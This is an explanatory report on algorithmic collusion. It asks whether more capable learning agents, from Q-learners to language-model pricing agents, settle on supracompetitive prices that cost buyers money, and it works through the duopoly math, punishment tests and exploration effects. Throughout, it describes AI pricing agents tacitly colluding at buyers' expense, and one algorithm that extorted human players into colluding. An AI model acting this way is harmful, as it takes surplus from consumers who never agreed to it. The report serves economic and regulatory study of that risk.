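# Does greater capability make learning agents find equilibria that exploit third parties?

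## The pricing game, the outsiders who pay, and what capability means

Algorithmic collusion occurs when learning programs raise prices above the competitive level without any human having designed them to do so. It is the best-known case of a wider problem. Learning agents are programs that change their behaviour in response to their results, and they often meet the same counterparts thousands of times. They can settle into a pattern of play that benefits all of them but harms a third party. A third party is anyone whose payoff depends on the agents' play but who does not choose a move in their game, such as buyers facing two sellers or an auctioneer facing a group of bidders.

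Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes an imaginary town where two widget merchants could both earn more by secretly agreeing to raise their prices. The agreement would be illegal, so they decide against the risk, and customers keep buying cheap widgets. The law protects customers in this way only if the merchants need to talk to coordinate their prices. Two pricing programs that adjust to each other's prices may reach the same high price without any conversation that a court could find. Some evidence from real markets suggests that this happens. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites a finding by Assad and colleagues that margins on German petrol rose by 28 percent in local two-seller markets when both sellers adopted pricing software, while prices in local monopolies did not change.

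When such agents become more capable, do outcomes of this kind become more common, arrive sooner, or cost the outsiders more? Competition protects buyers because each seller can gain by undercutting the other. A better learner should discover that gain sooner, but it should also learn sooner how the other seller responds. It is hard to tell which effect is stronger without a market in which everything can be calculated.

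### The standard pricing game

Many of the experiments use the same small market. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for simple learning algorithms, and *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) later used it for agents built on language models, so very different learners can be compared in the same setting.

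Two sellers each offer one product. In every period both choose a price at the same moment, buyers respond, and each seller sees both prices and its own profit. Then the next period begins. Economists call a market where two sellers compete on price a Bertrand duopoly. In the textbook version the products are identical, the cheaper seller takes every buyer, and competition pushes the price down to cost. The standard game is gentler. Its products differ a little, so a seller who charges slightly more keeps some of its buyers. A formula known as logit demand gives the share of potential buyers who choose seller 1:

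q₁ = exp((2 − p₁)/μ) / D, where D = exp((2 − p₁)/μ) + exp((2 − p₂)/μ) + 1

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and 2 is the quality of each product, in units of money. The parameter μ, set at 0.25, measures how much tastes differ; the closer it is to zero, the more readily buyers switch to the cheaper product. The 1 at the end of D represents the outside option of buying nothing, which has a value of zero. Each unit costs 1 to supply, so seller 1 earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁ per period.

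Because some buyers take the outside option, the most profitable joint price is finite, as *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) points out for this same duopoly. Without that option, two sellers acting together could keep raising the price forever without losing any buyers.

Two prices serve as benchmarks. The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of the game played once: the price at which neither seller gains by changing its own price while the other stays put. The monopoly price is the one that maximises the sellers' joint profit. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, derives both step by step. A seller considering a small price rise gains a little on every unit it still sells and loses the margin on the buyers who leave. The two effects balance when

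competitive price = 1 + μ / (1 − s)

where s is the share of buyers that each seller has at that price. Since s itself depends on the price, the equation needs a numerical solution, which is 1.4729, with each seller serving 47 percent of potential buyers. For an owner of both products the sum changes in one place. A buyer who leaves one product for the other is still a customer, so only those who stop buying altogether count as lost:

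monopoly price = 1 + μ / (1 − 2s)

This gives a price of 1.925, at which each seller sells to 36 percent of potential buyers. A price or profit is supracompetitive if it is above the competitive level, whatever the reason.

The table shows the results of these formulas for one period, with the number of potential buyers set to 1. In the last row, one seller charges the monopoly price and the other chooses the price that earns it the most in response.

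| Situation | Prices | Profit of each seller | Buyers who buy nothing | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price | 1.47 | 0.223 | 6% | 0.715 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.92 | 0.337 | 27% | 0.327 |
| One undercuts the monopoly price | 1.66 and 1.92 | 0.412 and 0.201 | 16% | 0.457 |

### What the buyers lose

Economists define collusion partly by its harm to outsiders. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) describes tacit collusion as sellers' ability to coordinate, even without an explicit agreement, to raise prices or profits at consumers' expense. In the standard pricing game, the size of this harm is easy to calculate.

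Consumer surplus is the difference between what a purchase is worth to buyers and what they pay for it. Under logit demand, it equals μ ln D plus a constant that cancels when two prices are compared. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses this formula to measure consumer surplus in experimental markets. With μ = 0.25 and the constant left out, surplus is 0.25 × ln 17.47 = 0.715 at the competitive price and 0.25 × ln 3.70 = 0.327 at the monopoly price. Buyers therefore lose 0.388 per period when the price rises from the competitive to the monopoly level.

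The sellers together gain 2 × (0.337 − 0.223), or about 0.229, so buyers lose roughly 1.70 for every 1.00 that the sellers gain. The remaining 0.159 of the buyers' loss is the value of trades that no longer happen. More than a quarter of potential buyers now buy nothing, and many of them valued the product at more than the 1 it costs to supply.

The size of the sellers' gain relative to the buyers' loss changes with the number of sellers. In Lee's version, which has four sellers and otherwise the same parameters, the competitive price is 1.331 and the monopoly price is 2.054. Moving from the competitive to the monopoly price raises each seller's profit from 0.0815 to 0.2011, a joint gain of 0.48, and lowers consumer surplus from 1.02 to 0.36, a loss of 0.66. With four sellers, buyers have more surplus at the competitive price, so they have more to lose.

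### The collusion index

Researchers usually report how far a market has moved towards monopoly as a single number, the collusion index Δ:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A market scores 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price, which is the definition Calvano and colleagues used.

Suppose both sellers charge 1.70, halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. Each earns 0.304, which is 71 percent of the way from the competitive profit to the monopoly profit, so Δ is 0.71. Δ is above 0.50 because profit rises steeply just above the competitive price and flattens out near the monopoly price. Garra defines the index using prices instead, which gives 0.50 for the same market. Anyone comparing Δ across experiments therefore needs to check which definition each one uses.

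Another flaw of the profit version is that a low Δ is good for buyers only if the price is also low. If both sellers' prices rise to 2.35, so many buyers leave that each seller's profit falls back to its competitive level of 0.223, and Δ is 0. The buyers' surplus is then about 0.10, compared with 0.715 at the competitive price. Lee encountered this problem in one set of four-seller markets, where the average Δ was −0.15 at an average price of 2.62, far above the monopoly price.

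### How a threat can hold the price up

At the monopoly price, each seller can profit by undercutting the other, and has no reason not to if the game is played only once. If the rival charges 1.92, the most profitable reply is about 1.66. Cutting to that price raises the undercutter's profit from 0.337 to 0.412 and lowers the rival's to 0.201, which is less than the rival would earn under open competition.

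Repetition supplies one. Suppose each seller follows the rule "charge the monopoly price as long as both of us always have; after any undercut, charge the competitive price for ever". Game theorists call this a grim-trigger strategy. An undercutter now gains 0.074 in the current period and loses 0.115 (the gap between monopoly and competitive profit) in every period afterwards. How much those later losses weigh depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of one unit of profit earned next period. A loss of 0.115 in every future period is worth 0.115 × δ/(1 − δ) today, so undercutting does not pay when

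0.115 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.074

which rearranges to δ ≥ 0.074 / (0.074 + 0.115), or about 0.39. Calvano and colleagues give a threshold of about 40 percent for the same strategy. Their own agents had a discount factor of 0.95. At that value a seller who holds the monopoly price for ever expects profits worth 6.75 today, while one who undercuts and then suffers the punishment expects 4.65.

The threat to punish by charging the competitive price is also credible, because when both sellers charge that price, neither gains by changing its own.

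With four sellers, the temptation to undercut is greater because an undercutter takes buyers from three rivals at once. The best undercut in Lee's market is a price of about 1.61, which earns 0.355, compared with 0.201 at the monopoly price and 0.0815 under competition. The same calculation puts the threshold for δ at about 0.56, which is higher but still easy for software to meet. According to Bichler and colleagues, the average product price on Amazon was reportedly changing every ten minutes by 2018. Firms barely discount profits over ten minutes, so δ is very close to 1, and impatience is unlikely to protect buyers in markets where prices change this quickly.

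### What can last and what a learner will reach

The calculation above is an instance of the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. If the players in a repeated game are patient enough, a Nash equilibrium can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player a higher payoff than the others could force it down to. A strategy here is a rule that chooses a player's next move based on the history of play, and in a Nash equilibrium no player gains by changing its strategy alone.

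At a discount factor of 0.95, grim-trigger strategies in the standard duopoly can support every common price from 1.47 to about 2.30. This range includes prices above the monopoly price of 1.92, which leave both sellers and buyers worse off than under monopoly. Supporting a price of 1.70 requires a discount factor of only 0.17. The competitive price remains an equilibrium at every discount factor, because neither seller gains by deviating if the other always charges it.

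So the theorem is nearly useless for prediction. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, showed that over a finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game, equilibrium puts virtually no restriction on what an observer might see. This holds even for perfect equilibrium, a stricter notion that rules out empty threats.

The folk theorem concerns players who already have strategies, whereas a learning agent starts without one. It does not know the demand formula or how its rival will respond to a price cut, and the rival is changing its own behaviour at the same time. Which of the many possible outcomes two such agents settle on, if they settle at all, depends on how they learn. Bichler and colleagues report that there is no comprehensive theory yet of when learning algorithms converge to an equilibrium and when they produce high prices, price cycles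 or chaos. Researchers therefore run experiments to see what happens, and the agents' capability could affect the outcome.

### The components of capability

Making sellers more capable can lower the price or keep it high, depending on which skill improves. Suppose two sellers can each work out the most profitable reply to the other's latest price, but neither looks beyond the current period. Starting from the monopoly price and replying in turn, they charge 1.66, 1.55, 1.51, 1.49, and within a few more steps about 1.47. If they get better at finding the best reply, buyers get the competitive price sooner. But if they can also foresee the punishment worked out above, they may never make the first cut.

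For this reason, "capability", meaning how well an agent learns and plans, is too broad a term to test against evidence, so it helps to split it into five components.

An agent with a higher learning speed needs fewer periods to turn experience into a good strategy. The agents in Calvano and colleagues' study were slow by design. They used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of every price in every situation, and they updated one entry at a time. In the duopoly, the table had 3,375 entries.

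Exploration is how widely, and for how long, an agent tries prices that look worse than its current best. Without it, an agent can miss a better price. Exploring lowers the agent's profit in the meantime, and Calvano and colleagues point out the less obvious drawback that an agent that experiments a lot makes the market noisier for its rival, so the rival finds it harder to learn.

Memory is how much of the past an agent can take into account when it sets a price. Unlike the other components, it changes which outcomes can last. A seller with no record of yesterday's prices cannot retaliate against a rival that undercut it yesterday, so the threat of retaliation cannot deter undercutting.

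Opponent modelling is the ability to predict how another agent will act and react. A simple learner treats its rival's past prices as one more feature of its environment, but an agent with a model of its rival can estimate what the rival will charge next if the agent cuts its own price today.

Prior knowledge is what an agent has already learned when the first period begins. The Q-learning agents had none, but an agent built on a language model has what it learned in training, so it doesn't need a long trial period in the market. When Fish and colleagues asked their agents whether a price below the competitor's typically sells more, the agents consistently said yes, though nothing in their instructions had told them so.

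A researcher working with Q-learning can change one of these while holding the rest fixed, for instance by lengthening the memory by one period. But a newer language model may learn faster from a price history, predict rivals better and know more economics than its predecessor, so a researcher who finds that the two play the pricing game differently can't tell which of these improvements was responsible.

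### Capability and disposition

Two equally capable agents may also behave differently because they differ in disposition, a model's tendency to open with a high price, follow its rivals or undercut them. Lee's experiment used four language models from four companies, each the cheapest its maker offered and each with its step-by-step reasoning turned down as far as possible. One model's agents opened at exactly 3.00 in all 220 cases, and another's opened at exactly 2.50 in all 220. The agents had not yet seen any results, so learning from results cannot explain the difference.

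Lee describes the models as roughly equal in capability. The match is loose, since list prices for input text ranged from $0.05 to $1.00 per million tokens (word fragments), and a twentyfold difference in price may well go with some difference in ability. But opening prices that never vary across 220 cases look far more like habit than the result of better or worse reasoning about demand. If a stronger model colludes more, the reason may therefore be that it learned a habit of opening high in training, and its successor may learn a different one.

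### What might change, and for whom

When capability makes a difference, it can do so in three ways that are easy to confuse. High prices may occur in a larger share of otherwise identical markets, they may arrive sooner, or they may settle at a higher level.

A mean Δ combines how often markets depart from the competitive outcome with how far they depart from it. A mean of 0.4 could come from ten markets at 0.4, or from five competitive markets and five at 0.8. Lee found cases of the second kind, in which the average fell between clusters of results and matched no actual market. A forecaster would want to distinguish the two, because in the second example buyers in half the markets lose nothing, and the question to study becomes what makes a market competitive or not.

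Whether a laboratory result matters in practice depends on how quickly the agents settle. Calvano and colleagues' agents typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods. If agents set a price every ten minutes, half a million periods would take nine and a half years, by which time the product would probably have left the market. Fish and colleagues' experiments lasted 300 periods, a little over two days at the same pace. Even if both kinds of agent ended at the same Δ, only the faster kind would be likely to cost real buyers money.

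It also matters whose capability rises. If all the sellers upgrade together, as when they buy the same new pricing tool, each faces a rival as able as itself. If only one upgrades, it may use its advantage against the other seller rather than the buyers. In the last row of the table, the undercutter takes profit from its rival and the buyers' surplus rises from 0.327 to 0.457. Exploiting a weaker competitor in this way benefits outsiders, at least while it lasts. But the stronger seller could equally lead the weaker one up to a high price and keep it there. In the German petrol markets, by Lee's account of the same research by Assad and colleagues, margins rose when both sellers had adopted pricing software but not when only one had.

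## Collusion, mutual error and how to tell them apart

Two sellers may both charge the monopoly price because each expects a price war if it undercuts, or because neither has noticed that undercutting would be profitable. Buyers lose the same amount in both cases, but greater capability should end only the second. A seller will undercut once it learns enough to see the profit, but if it correctly expects a price war, it has no reason to cut its price however capable it becomes.

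### Three causes of a high price

The difference between collusion and mutual error is easiest to see in the standard pricing game with only two prices allowed, the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) uses this version because sellers who remember one period have only 16 strategies each, so a computer can check all 256 pairs. Each seller earns 0.3375 when both charge the high price and 0.2229 when both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 0.3679 and its rival earns 0.1180.

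In tacit collusion, a threat keeps the price high. Suppose both sellers follow the win-stay lose-shift rule, charging the high price if their prices matched last period and the low price otherwise. A seller that undercuts gains 0.0304 now. In the next period both charge the low price, which costs the undercutter 0.1146, and then both return to the high price. At a discount factor of 0.95, that later loss is worth 0.109 today, so undercutting doesn't pay.

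Mutual error can keep prices high without any threat of retaliation. Suppose two sellers keep only a running average of what each price has earned them. By chance, they have always tried the same price at the same time, each earning 0.2229 per period at the low price and 0.3375 at the high price. The high price looks better, so both settle on it and stop experimenting. Either could now earn 0.3679 per period by undercutting, because the other would not react. But neither has ever undercut the other, so neither has seen that profit.

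In one-sided exploitation, only one seller makes the mistake. Seller 2 charges 1.92 whatever happens, and seller 1 has learned to undercut it by charging 1.47 every period. Seller 2 could nearly double its profit by matching seller 1's price.

These cases differ in their deviation gain, the extra profit an agent could earn by switching to its best response against the other agent's learned strategy. The deviation gain is zero for every agent at an equilibrium.

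| Cause | Prices | Profits per period | Deviation gain per period | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit collusion | 1.92 and 1.92 | 0.3375 each | none | 0.327 |
| Mutual error | 1.92 and 1.92 | 0.3375 each | 0.0304 each | 0.327 |
| One-sided exploitation | 1.47 and 1.92 | 0.3679 and 0.1180 | none for seller 1, 0.1049 for seller 2 | 0.590 |

If seller 2 is likely to catch on eventually, seller 1 can settle for a smaller advantage. Suppose seller 1 undercuts in every fourth period and charges the high price in the other three, and both sellers enforce this pattern with a grim trigger. Seller 1 then averages 0.345 and seller 2 averages 0.283. Seller 2 does best to accept this, because it would earn only 0.223 under open competition. The arrangement is tacit collusion with unequal shares, and buyers' surplus averages only 0.393. *Algorithmic Collusion in Cournot Duopoly Market* (2018)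 describes an algorithm built to do something similar in a laboratory market where sellers choose quantities. It extorted human players into colluding and took the larger profit.

Economists disagree about how much of this to call collusion. Joseph Harrington's definition requires "strategies that embody a reward–punishment scheme", which excludes mutual error. Cho and Williams (2024) adopt that definition in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* and model two pricing algorithms with no channel for open or implicit collusion. Prices in their model still rise repeatedly above the competitive level.

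Other definitions are based on the outcome. Den Boer and Meylahn proposed a mathematical definition in a 2024 preprint. Bichler and colleagues describe an earlier version by den Boer as similar to their own, which requires only a supracompetitive outcome that nobody programmed in. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) defines collusion as agents keeping their payoffs above the competitive level at the expense of a third party, whose welfare falls below its competitive level. An outcome definition is enough for measuring what buyers lose, but it doesn't show whether better agents would go on charging the same price.

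### The argument from fewer mistakes

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call high prices "genuine" collusion when threats sustain them and "spurious" when the agents are missing a chance to earn more. They suggest that smarter algorithms may avoid the spurious kind. Agents make fewer mistakes as they get better at learning, so greater capability should remove the high prices that come from error. An equilibrium contains no mistakes to correct, so collusive prices should remain, or spread as agents get better at finding such equilibria.

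The premise about mistakes holds for an agent that learns in an unchanging environment. Den Boer and colleagues cite two results from pricing games that also support it. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that their agents priced competitively once they also considered what untried prices would have earned, and Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov found that more sophisticated algorithms defect to competitive prices.

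It is less safe when the rival is learning too. In the mutual-error example, both sellers had accurately recorded that the low price earned 0.2229 whenever they tried it, and a faster learner would only have trusted that figure sooner. They were misled because they experimented in step. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) describes a case that Hansen, Misra and Pai found with UCB, an algorithm that picks the price whose profit could plausibly be the highest. When the noise in profits was small enough, two copies of UCB began to test prices in a correlated way and ended up above the competitive price. Less noise normally helps a learner, but here it led both learners to the same mistake. When Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner combined different algorithms in one market, prices quickly fell to the competitive level. An upgrade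 that gives every seller the same improved algorithm might therefore leave the error in place.

The other premise, that equilibria survive improvement, is true by definition as long as the available strategies stay the same. *Pricing with algorithms* (2022) gives an example in which two sellers each choose an algorithm that sets their price based on their rival's. Each algorithm is a best response to the other, yet prices still end up above the competitive level, so good optimisation by itself doesn't protect buyers.

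But a better agent may see options that its predecessor did not. At a discount factor of 0.5, win-stay lose-shift deters an undercut to 1.47, which gains 0.030 but later loses 0.057 in present value. If an agent discovers that it can undercut to 1.66 instead, the gain rises to 0.074 and the threat is too weak to deter it. Experimenting can also destroy the equilibrium. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that at a discount factor of 0.95, win-stay lose-shift is an equilibrium only if each agent picks its price at random less than 29 percent of the time. And agents that improve can stay at the competitive equilibrium just as easily, so the argument doesn't show which of the two a better learner will reach.

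Firms can also replace the whole algorithm. Den Boer and colleagues matched Q-learning against Exp3, an algorithm that gradually shifts towards prices with good past results and has a guaranteed limit on how badly it can do. They scored each seller with a version of Δ based on discounted profit. At a discount factor of 0.9999, two Q-learners scored 0.49 each. If one seller switched to Exp3, it scored 0.62 and its rival scored 0.26. If both switched, they scored 0.37 each, so each seller gains by switching whatever its rival does, but both do worse than if neither had switched.

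This is weaker evidence against lasting collusion than it appears. The score covered about 84,500 periods, and at the end the Q-learner was still choosing at random more than 70 percent of the time. Exp3 was beating a rival that was still experimenting, and no collusion had yet formed for it to break.

### Four tests and their blind spots

A high price alone doesn't show whether agents are colluding or making a mutual error, so researchers intervene. In the best-known test, the experimenter waits until two agents have settled, then forces one to undercut the other for a single period by charging the most profitable reply to its rival's price. Both agents then return to their own strategies while the experimenter records prices and profits. The result looks like punishment followed by forgiveness if the rival cuts its price, both prices later recover, and the undercutter earns less discounted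 profit than it would have without the undercut.

A price cut isn't necessarily a punishment, as Dorner (2021) points out in *Algorithmic collusion*. If one seller drops its price from 1.92 to 1.66, its rival's most profitable reply is 1.55, so any competitor would cut to 1.55. Only a deeper cut sacrifices some of the rival's own profit to punish the first seller, which is strong evidence of an attempt to collude. *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) applies a looser standard, counting any price reduction by the rival within five periods as support for cooperation.

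Even a complete drop and recovery in prices can mislead. Den Boer and colleagues constructed an example in the two-price game where both sellers charge the high price unless seller 1 alone undercut in the last period, in which case both charge the low price. If seller 1 is forced to undercut, both charge the low price for one period and then return to the high one, and seller 1 loses overall at any discount factor above 0.265. Yet seller 1 never reacts when seller 2 undercuts, so seller 2 could undercut for ever and earn 0.3679 each period. Forcing seller 2 to undercut as well would have revealed this, but with fifteen prices there are far more possible deviations than one forced cut can test.

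In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, Courthoud (2021) studied agents that could see their own last price but not their rival's. When one agent was forced to undercut, its rival couldn't respond and kept its price high. The undercutting agent then lowered its price further for a few periods and lost profit, in effect punishing itself. It never learned that continuing to undercut would be profitable because, once it had almost stopped exploring, it practically never tried an unusual price two periods in a row.

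Calculating the deviation gain catches such cases. With fifteen prices and a memory of one period, a strategy is a table with 225 entries, one for each pair of prices in the last period. The experimenter freezes the rival's table, so the rival becomes a fixed part of the environment. Dynamic programming, which works out the value of each situation under the best possible play, then finds the most profitable plan against that table. The resulting gain is exact, but it is zero at both competitive and collusive equilibria, so the experimenter also has to check the price level. A large gain also doesn't mean that a realistic learner would find the more profitable plan.

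Courthoud's own test searches for a more profitable strategy by freezing one agent, resetting the other's exploration to its starting level and training it again. In Courthoud's simulations, the retrained agent found such a strategy against a rival that had learned to keep prices high, but not against a rival that always charged the competitive price. Courthoud proposed this as a way to detect collusion. It is better described as a way to detect mistakes, because retraining cannot find either agent a more profitable strategy in a true collusive equilibrium, so a pair that had reached one would pass as competitive. A poor learner may also miss a gain that dynamic programming would find.

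In the last test, the experimenter freezes agents from separate training runs and has them play each other. If each has learned a general strategy for keeping prices high, prices should stay high. If prices collapse, that suggests the original partners had only adapted to each other, but it doesn't rule out real threats between them. For example, two grim-trigger sellers, one trained to hold a price of 1.92 and the other 1.85, would each treat the other's normal price as a violation and start a price war.

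### Do Q-learners' punishments deter anything?

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues argued that their Q-learners really were colluding, based on what happened when one was forced to undercut the other. The rival cut its price, and both prices typically recovered within five to seven periods. In 2023, they defended this interpretation against examples of Q-learners that reach high prices where collusion is impossible.

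One experiment compared two ways of exploring in a market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2. Some agents started with estimates far above any profit they could earn, so each price they tried earned less than estimated and they moved on to another. The rest tried prices at random, less and less often. Among agents without memory, which cannot retaliate, those that explored at random almost always settled at 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, while those that started with inflated estimates settled well above that price.

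The more informative comparison gave the agents a one-period memory and varied the discount factor. Later punishment does not deter an agent that values only today's profit, so any high price it charges must be a mistake. The agents with inflated estimates charged high prices even with a discount factor close to zero. The randomly exploring agents priced competitively when the discount factor was low and earned more than 80 percent of monopoly profit when it was high enough. Forced undercuts led to punishment among these randomly exploring agents when the discount factor was high, but not among agents with inflated estimates that had no memory or a low discount factor.

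This is good evidence that future payoffs affect what these agents learn, but the discount factor also affects how well they learn. In den Boer and colleagues' two-price simulations, the share of runs that ended in a collusive equilibrium fell to zero as the discount factor approached 1, where collusion should in theory be easiest to sustain. They suspect that the agents' value estimates have too far to grow before exploration ends.

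In 1,000 runs of the two-price game at a discount factor of 0.95, 41 percent ended with both sellers using win-stay lose-shift, 2.4 percent with both using grim trigger and 3.6 percent with both always charging the low price. The remaining 53 percent did not end in an equilibrium. Both sellers charged the high price about 75 percent of the time, so at least two fifths of that high pricing came from pairs outside any collusive equilibrium. Much of the high pricing was therefore due to mistakes, though Q-learners can clearly learn real punishment strategies. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) likewise reports that the most successful Q-learners in its simple market learned win-stay lose-shift.

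With the full set of fifteen prices, Epivent and Lambin (2024) found in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* that aggressive price wars follow price increases as well as cuts. Some of their agents settled on outcomes worse than the competitive one and punished departures from those outcomes. Calvano and colleagues replied in the 2023 paper that grim trigger also punishes higher prices, so this behaviour still counts as genuine collusion, although they found it puzzling that agents should learn it by trial and error. In a conference abstract, Lambin calls the apparent punishments spurious and attributes the high prices to simultaneous learning.

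Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, ran the largest check so far. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the standard duopoly for two million periods each, then switched learning off. The average Δ, measured with prices, was 0.67. They then forced one agent to undercut the other. As usual, the rival cut its price (in 1,013 pairs), play returned to its old pattern (in 1,006), and the undercut was unprofitable (in 92 percent).

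They then looked for signs that this was a working punishment:

- When they forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival still cut its own, from about 1.78 to 1.51, in 960 of the pairs.
- They matched the agents with a grim-trigger opponent that was ready to cooperate. Within four periods, 77 percent had undercut it and set off permanent punishment.
- In 914 pairs, every one of the 225 possible starting points led to the same final pattern of prices, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance at all.
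- Agents from different runs, paired with each other, had an average Δ of only 0.13.

None of these results alone distinguishes collusion from mutual error. Win-stay lose-shift in the two-price game also leads back to high prices from every starting point, and it is a real collusive equilibrium. An agent trained with a forgiving partner could not have learned that another opponent never forgives. The deviation gain is harder to reconcile with a collusive equilibrium. The average agent could have raised its discounted profit by 17.5 percent against its partner's frozen strategy, and both agents were already playing a best response in only one of 1,024 pairs. In five further pairs, trained until their strategies were stable as in the original study, the average possible gain was still 10.4 percent.

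These figures are hard to reconcile with the 2020 study, in which about half the runs reached an equilibrium along the path the agents actually followed. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think a difference in testing could explain the gap. As they read it, the 2020 study checked whether an agent could gain by changing one price and then returning to its old strategy, whereas dynamic programming also finds plans that deviate repeatedly. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), which studies a different learning method, reports punishment in every run that reached equilibrium play, and steadier punishment than Q-learners produce. But it also tests only a single undercut, so it could miss profitable plans that deviate repeatedly.

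If that reading is right, the same pair of agents can be both colluding and making a mistake. The threat deters an agent that considers only a one-period undercut, but an agent able to plan a longer deviation would deviate. Prices might then stay high as agents become somewhat more capable and fall as they improve further.

Fewer mistakes could also help the sellers. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso offered the agents 200 prices instead of 15 with no extra training, which left far more of the table unexplored. These less prepared agents colluded less, with the average Δ falling from 0.64 to 0.23.

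All these gains are measured against a rival that has stopped learning. A rival that was still learning would respond to the new strategy, and the two might return to high prices. Calvano and colleagues saw something like this in 2020 when they paired agents from different runs and let them keep learning. The agents' Δ dropped from 85 percent to about 20 percent, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods.

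## Exploration: evidence from Q-learning

A Q-learning agent learns what a price earns only by charging it. If it stops experimenting too early, it may never discover that undercutting its rival is profitable, and buyers keep paying high prices as a result. More exploration should prevent this, but the agent also has to experiment to learn how its rival responds to a price cut, so more exploration might instead help both sellers learn to collude.

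### How a Q-learner sets its price

In Calvano and colleagues' version of the standard pricing game, each agent chooses among 15 prices from 1.43 to 1.97 and remembers both sellers' prices from the previous period. An agent can therefore face 15 × 15 = 225 situations, called states. Its table has a row for each state and a column for each price, which makes 3,375 entries. The entry Q(s, p) is the agent's estimate of the total discounted profit it will earn if it charges price p in state s and then charges the price with the highest entry in each later state.

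In each period the agent looks up the row for the current state. Usually it charges the price with the highest entry, but sometimes it picks one of the 15 at random. It then sees its profit π and the new state s′, and corrects the single entry it has just used:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [π + δ × highest entry in row s′]

The bracketed term is a new estimate of the price's value, equal to the profit just earned plus the discounted value of the next state. The learning rate α sets how far the stored estimate moves towards the new one. At α = 0.15, the starting guess still has about 4 percent of the weight after 20 visits to an entry. A higher rate makes the agent learn more from each visit but forget earlier ones sooner.

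The probability of a random choice, ε, starts at 1 and falls as ε = e^(−βt), where t is the number of periods so far. At β = 0.000004, the value in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, an agent picks at random 67 percent of the time after 100,000 periods, 14 percent after 500,000 and 2 percent after a million. This exploration is crude because the agent tries unpromising prices as often as promising ones. The newer learning method in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* also learns where to explore.

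A single Q-learner in an unchanging environment will reach the best policy if it explores enough, but two Q-learners have no such guarantee because each keeps changing the other's environment.

### Locking in a high price, by hand

A few updates show how two learners can get stuck. In the two-price game from the last section, each seller earns 0.3375 if both charge the high price and 0.2229 if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 0.3679 and its rival earns 0.1180. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In this example, the sellers have no memory and a discount factor of zero, so neither can threaten the other. To make the changes easy to see, α is 0.5, so each update averages the old estimate and the latest profit. The starting estimate for each price is its average profit against a rival that chooses at random.

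| Period | Seller 1 | Seller 2 | Seller 1's estimates (low, high) | Seller 2's estimates (low, high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.295, 0.228 | 0.295, 0.228 |
| 1 | low | low | 0.259, 0.228 | 0.259, 0.228 |
| 2 | low | low | 0.241, 0.228 | 0.241, 0.228 |
| 3 | high (random) | high (random) | 0.241, 0.283 | 0.241, 0.283 |
| 4 | high | high | 0.241, 0.310 | 0.241, 0.310 |
| 5 | low (random) | high | 0.304, 0.310 | 0.241, 0.214 |
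| 6 | high | low | 0.304, 0.214 | 0.304, 0.214 |
| 7 | low | low | 0.264, 0.214 | 0.264, 0.214 |

If exploration ended after period 4, both sellers would charge the high price forever. Each values the low price at 0.241, although undercutting would now earn 0.368, and a seller updates its estimate for a price only when it charges that price. In period 5 one seller happens to undercut, and within two periods both are back at the low price. They will stay there until both happen to try the high price in the same period. The price that buyers pay permanently once exploration ends therefore depends on which of these chance events happened last.

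### The 2020 experiment

Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of α and β in the full game. They treated the agents as settled once neither had changed its preferred price in any state for 100,000 periods. Settling took 850,000 periods on average in the middle of the parameter range, and several million with very extensive exploration. The collusion index Δ was between 0.70 and 0.90 throughout the range, and 0.85 in the main experiment.

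When they forced one agent to undercut, this lowered its discounted profit in more than 95 percent of cases, typically by 3 to 4 percent. If both sellers had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price to about 1.54 whether the undercut was large or small. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso have since shown that this pattern doesn't establish that retaliation works as a deterrent, for the reasons given in the last section.

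In the 2020 results, Δ tended to be highest where exploration faded slowly and the learning rate was low, although taking either too far lowered it again. Equilibrium play was much more common with extensive exploration. When Calvano and colleagues added a third seller, the table grew to about 50,000 entries and Δ dropped to 0.64. They then let exploration fade more slowly, to give the agents time to fill the larger table, and Δ rose to nearly 0.75. If the sellers had kept prices high only because they hadn't found the profitable undercut, extra exploration should have lowered Δ. The learning rate fell at the same time, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exploration. However, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's agents with 200 prices, which explored too little of their table, also colluded less.

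### The case that high prices come from too little exploration

Other economists read the evidence the opposite way. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had learning agents operate batteries using only past market prices and their own payoffs. The agents quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin argued that imperfect exploration could explain this without the agents being very sophisticated.

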